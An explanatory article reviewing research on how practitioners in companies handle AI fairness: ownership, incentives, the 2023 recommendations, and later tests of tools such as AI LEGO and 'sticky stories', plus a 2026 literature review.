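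Earlier research had found that engineers and designers saw product managers as gatekeepers who decided whether ethical concerns would affect a product. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails", maintaining standards that their superiors had set. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling responsibility. One interviewee, Peter, said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tools he used. People who seemed to MLE1 to be dodging responsibility may therefore sometimes have sincerely believed that someone else had it.

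Generative AI can make ownership harder to settle, because product teams often build on other teams' models. P1 in the accessibility study, who worked on an application for outside customers that used another team's model, did not know who would be responsible if it produced skewed images of people. P12 described a software team and a hardware team passing an accessibility problem back and forth "like a hot potato".

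The later studies also support the claim about incentives. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". All 11 engineers in the recommender study spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and most were neutral about whether they should have more time for it. But in the survey, only 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge, while 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. The 77% figure is uncertain because 27% of respondents also ticked "none" on the same list, which brings the total to more than 100%. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, rewards alone would probably not be enough, because many people would still not know what to do.

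The survey also helps explain why privacy is a good place to start. Protecting data privacy was the most common responsible practice, at 47%, compared with 30% for fairness or bias testing. People who reported clear incentives at work were more likely to test for bias or audit their tools, but Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant link between incentives and protecting privacy. They suggest that individuals can take simple privacy steps on their own, while bias testing needs specialized tools, training and support from other teams.

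For each of the eight practices in the survey, the odds that a respondent had adopted it were between 1.9 and 4.4 times as high where leaders were committed to responsible AI. Quadrupling the odds less than quadruples the share of people. If 20% of people test for bias, the odds are 1 to 4, and quadrupling them gives 1 to 1, or 50%. These figures are correlations in people's reports about themselves and their employers. Committed leaders may cause more testing, but they may also hire people who would have done it anyway.

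## What did the authors recommend, and what has been tried since?

Deng and colleagues ended the 2023 paper by proposing that researchers develop better support for practitioners and that companies recognize and reward the work. They did not test any of these proposals.

| Proposal | Who should act | Finding it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that combine fairness statistics with user research | Researchers | Technical staff looked at model outputs, while UX and product staff looked at harms to users |
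| Guidelines for particular uses, such as healthcare chatbots | Researchers and practitioners | Practitioners spent a lot of effort making abstract guidance concrete |
| Structured discussion across roles | Researchers | Colleagues meant different things by fairness |
| Links between "privacy champions" and "fairness champions" | Researchers | Some participants relied on privacy reviews to get fairness work done |
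| Training and formal job descriptions | Companies | People did this work outside their official jobs |
| Credit in performance targets | Companies | Managers often did not notice or reward the work |

The proposed tools would help a team compare a data scientist's error rates with a UX researcher's interviews, as PM1 and UX5 tried to do in their co-evaluation meetings. Fairness toolkits mostly help with the error rates. The authors also suggest adding messages about users' experiences to the software in which engineers build models. An engineer checking the invented abuse filter might then see its false positive rate next to a message that people had lost posts reporting harassment. Engineers would learn about the problem in software they already use, and no one would have to reduce it to a score. But someone would still have to do the interviews and keep the messages up to date.

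With guidelines written for a particular use, employees like DS5 and PM1 would have less translating to do for their colleagues. For a healthcare chatbot, the authors imagine guidance on finding and reducing problems related to sex, gender and race, along with tools like Healthsheets, a form for documenting health datasets. Researchers would take on some of the employees' work, and would have to maintain separate guidance for many kinds of product.

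The authors want colleagues to use structured discussion to negotiate how to frame a fairness problem, which trade-offs between metrics to accept, and what fairness requires of their product. One of their models for this is Value Cards, a kit that uses debate to teach students about the social effects of machine learning.

Privacy champions are employees who push for privacy within their companies, often against competing priorities and with poor tools. The authors saw fairness champions in a similar position and wanted researchers to find ways for the two to work together. They left open how practitioners at a small company could proceed without an established privacy process to build on.

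### Putting a number on fairness work

The authors wanted companies to recognize that some employees had become translators, educators and advocates for fairness. They suggested that companies make these roles official through training and job descriptions, and count the time and effort people spend on them in performance targets such as key performance indicators.

The authors concede that such targets raise problems about "quantifying unobservable phenomena such as fairness", and they themselves warn elsewhere in the paper against reducing fairness to scores and percentages.

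The severity of the tension depends on what the company rewards. If it rewards the abuse filter's team for equal false positive rates, the retrained filter meets the target while still blocking half of group B's posts about harassment. If it rewards effort instead, as the authors propose, the UX researcher gets credit for the interviews that reveal the problem, but an hour in a pointless workshop earns the same credit. A manager could better test the work by asking which decisions it had changed, but the answer would take judgment and would be hard to turn into a target.

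### Testing AI LEGO

The closest later test of the 2023 proposals is a web tool called AI LEGO. A different team led from Carnegie Mellon built it and published the results in 2026. The team first interviewed eight practitioners, who agreed that technical staff should draft the plan for an AI product because they know what is feasible. Five of the eight described breakdowns when the plan then went to non-technical colleagues.

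With AI LEGO, an engineer lays out the plan as linked blocks on a shared canvas. The blocks represent eight stages of development, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback, and each has a prompt. The prompt for the testing stage covers how the team will evaluate the system and which metrics it will use. A product manager or designer can then select the same block and see a checklist question, such as whether those metrics are enough to judge success. The tool attaches their answer to the block for the engineer to see.

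The full version adds AI-generated personas. The product manager or designer describes someone the system might affect, or has the language model GPT-4 suggest someone, and then asks how that person would feel about the plan. GPT-4 generates the persona's likely concerns, and the reviewer has to decide whether they point to a real harm. In the developers' example, a product manager reviewing a film recommender creates a teenage film fan and realizes that the system needs age-appropriate recommendations.

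To test AI LEGO, the researchers recruited 18 practitioners in the US and formed six teams, each with an engineer, a product manager and a designer. Each engineer drafted three plans: one in Google Docs, one in a lighter version of AI LEGO without personas, and one in the full version. The order of the tools varied between teams. The products came from real AI incidents, with the names removed. The 12 product managers and designers then worked separately, spending about 15 minutes looking for harmful design choices in each of their team's plans. The Google Docs condition included a table from Microsoft's framework for identifying harms.

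Two of the researchers rated the likelihood and severity of each harm on a four-point scale, without knowing which tool the participant had used.

| Tool | Problematic design choices found (average) | Likelihood of the harms (median rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a harms table | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO without personas | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

All three differences in the number of problems were statistically significant. The researchers rated the harms found with either version of AI LEGO as more likely than those found with Google Docs, but their severity ratings did not differ significantly. With only 12 reviewers, the study could have missed smaller effects.

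The comparison between the two versions of AI LEGO is easier to interpret because engineers drafted plans in the same way for both, so the personas probably helped reviewers find the extra problems. The improvement over Google Docs could have come from clearer plans, better questions for the reviewers, or both. Several reviewers struggled with technical jargon in the Google Docs plans, and nobody reported this with AI LEGO.

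Finding about three times as many problems in 15 minutes would be useful to a team with little time for fairness work. But the test ended once reviewers had listed the problems, so it does not show whether the engineers would have changed their plans.

Some participants also doubted the personas. T4UX, a designer, worried that the reactions were "all AI-generated" and could not tell which harms were real or most important without separate research. The developers acknowledge that the personas may repeat biases in GPT-4's training data and are unlikely to reveal problems that people know about only from their own lives. They describe the personas as a starting point, not a substitute for talking to the people a system affects.

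AI LEGO therefore tests only part of what the 2023 authors proposed. They wanted tools that use evidence from actual users, while AI LEGO uses simulated ones. They also wanted colleagues to deliberate together, but the teammates in this test did not know each other and worked in separate sessions. The tool mainly helps engineers explain their plans to others. Its developers say that future work should also examine how others can share their knowledge with engineers, which was often harder in the 2023 study.

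The developers list other limits. All the participants were in the US, every team had the same three roles, and some scenarios were more complex than others. They also assumed that engineers would cooperate, which they acknowledge is not always true.

### Colleagues who see no problem

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues, including Deng, Eslami and Holstein, studied the people whom fairness champions have trouble reaching. The researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at an organization that already had templates, workflows and training for responsible AI (RAI). In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design template. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had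 complied.

The researchers studied only one organization and could not record the meetings. But their observations give reason for caution about several of the 2023 proposals, because clearer guidance and better forms had not made these employees interested. Nahar and colleagues also question whether people who must answer fairness questions in a privacy assessment, as at DS3's company, do more than the minimum.

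Their own solution was to use language models to write "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising and severe harms that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, a maintenance system delays repairs to an accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it. The elevator breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

The researchers tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already motivated to do this work. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary AI-written stories, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. This is encouraging evidence that a team can interest reluctant colleagues without giving them a score. However, the stories are deliberately dramatic, and a team that relied on them could overlook a modest gap in error rates that affects millions of people, because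 it might make a dull story.

The tests of AI LEGO and sticky stories measured more than whether people liked the tools. Participants noticed more possible harms, but the tests did not show that they built a fairer product. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), Berman, Goyal and Madaio found that researchers had mostly evaluated whether such tools were usable, not whether they changed how people developed AI.

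### What companies have taken up

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues gives a broader view of what has changed inside companies. It covers 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. The 2023 study is one of them, and Deng, Eslami and Holstein worked on both it and the review, so the review is not an independent check on the 2023 proposals. Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews, so the review can describe changes that practitioners reported but can rarely show what caused them or whether products became fairer.

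Companies seem to have made the most progress on creating formal roles. When Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs for responsible AI work. Studies from 2023 onward describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts with dedicated positions. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), Rismani and Moon set out the skills that such roles require and expected the roles to keep changing. Researchers may also find more specialists now partly because they can search for job titles. The reviewers still found responsible AI teams badly understaffed, particularly in design, user-facing and policy roles.

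Fairness testing has also become more formal. In early studies, practitioners described finding biases by chance or investigating them after "water cooler conversations". More recent participants often describe established procedures, and some teams consider possible biases while still formulating the problem. This progress may be uneven, since only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, which drew on interviews across 23 countries, is less encouraging. It reports that teams often prioritized model performance, deadlines and unfinished features over fairness.

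Performance targets also show signs of the proposed change, as some practitioners' KPIs now include producing good documentation for model evaluations. The reviewers cite two studies for this, so it may still be rare. Documentation is also among the easiest parts of the work to count. Such a target might reward MLE1 for updating the crash course, but probably not for persuading a reluctant engineer to read it.

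Companies have also connected AI oversight with privacy, though not necessarily as the 2023 authors imagined. The *AI Governance Profession Report* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says half of AI governance professionals typically belong to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. This could give fairness champions allies with formal authority, but those allies may have less time to help. ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that the median privacy team size had fallen from eight people to five in a year.

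More than 120 of the papers in the 2026 review report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. A similar number find that even people assigned to the work often lack the expertise or training for it. These totals combine early and recent papers, so they cannot show whether the problems have become less common, but the reviewers found both in recent studies too. Startups have particular difficulty finding the time and money. The reviewers still consider it an open question how small companies can sustain this work. The 2023 authors asked a similar question.

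Progress on specific guidelines has been slow. More than 100 papers describe guidance or tools too abstract for real projects. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these were not tied to particular stages of development. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage. People who build conversational systems still report trouble assessing problems such as emotional manipulation and inappropriate tone, so a team making a healthcare chatbot might find little guidance it could use directly.

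Most of the studies also concern predictive models, and the reviewers say it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI. A hiring model either invites an applicant or rejects them, so a data scientist can compare the results across groups. A chatbot might give two patients the same diagnosis but explain it more carefully to one of them. Practitioners in recent studies said they struggled to define fair output for generative systems.
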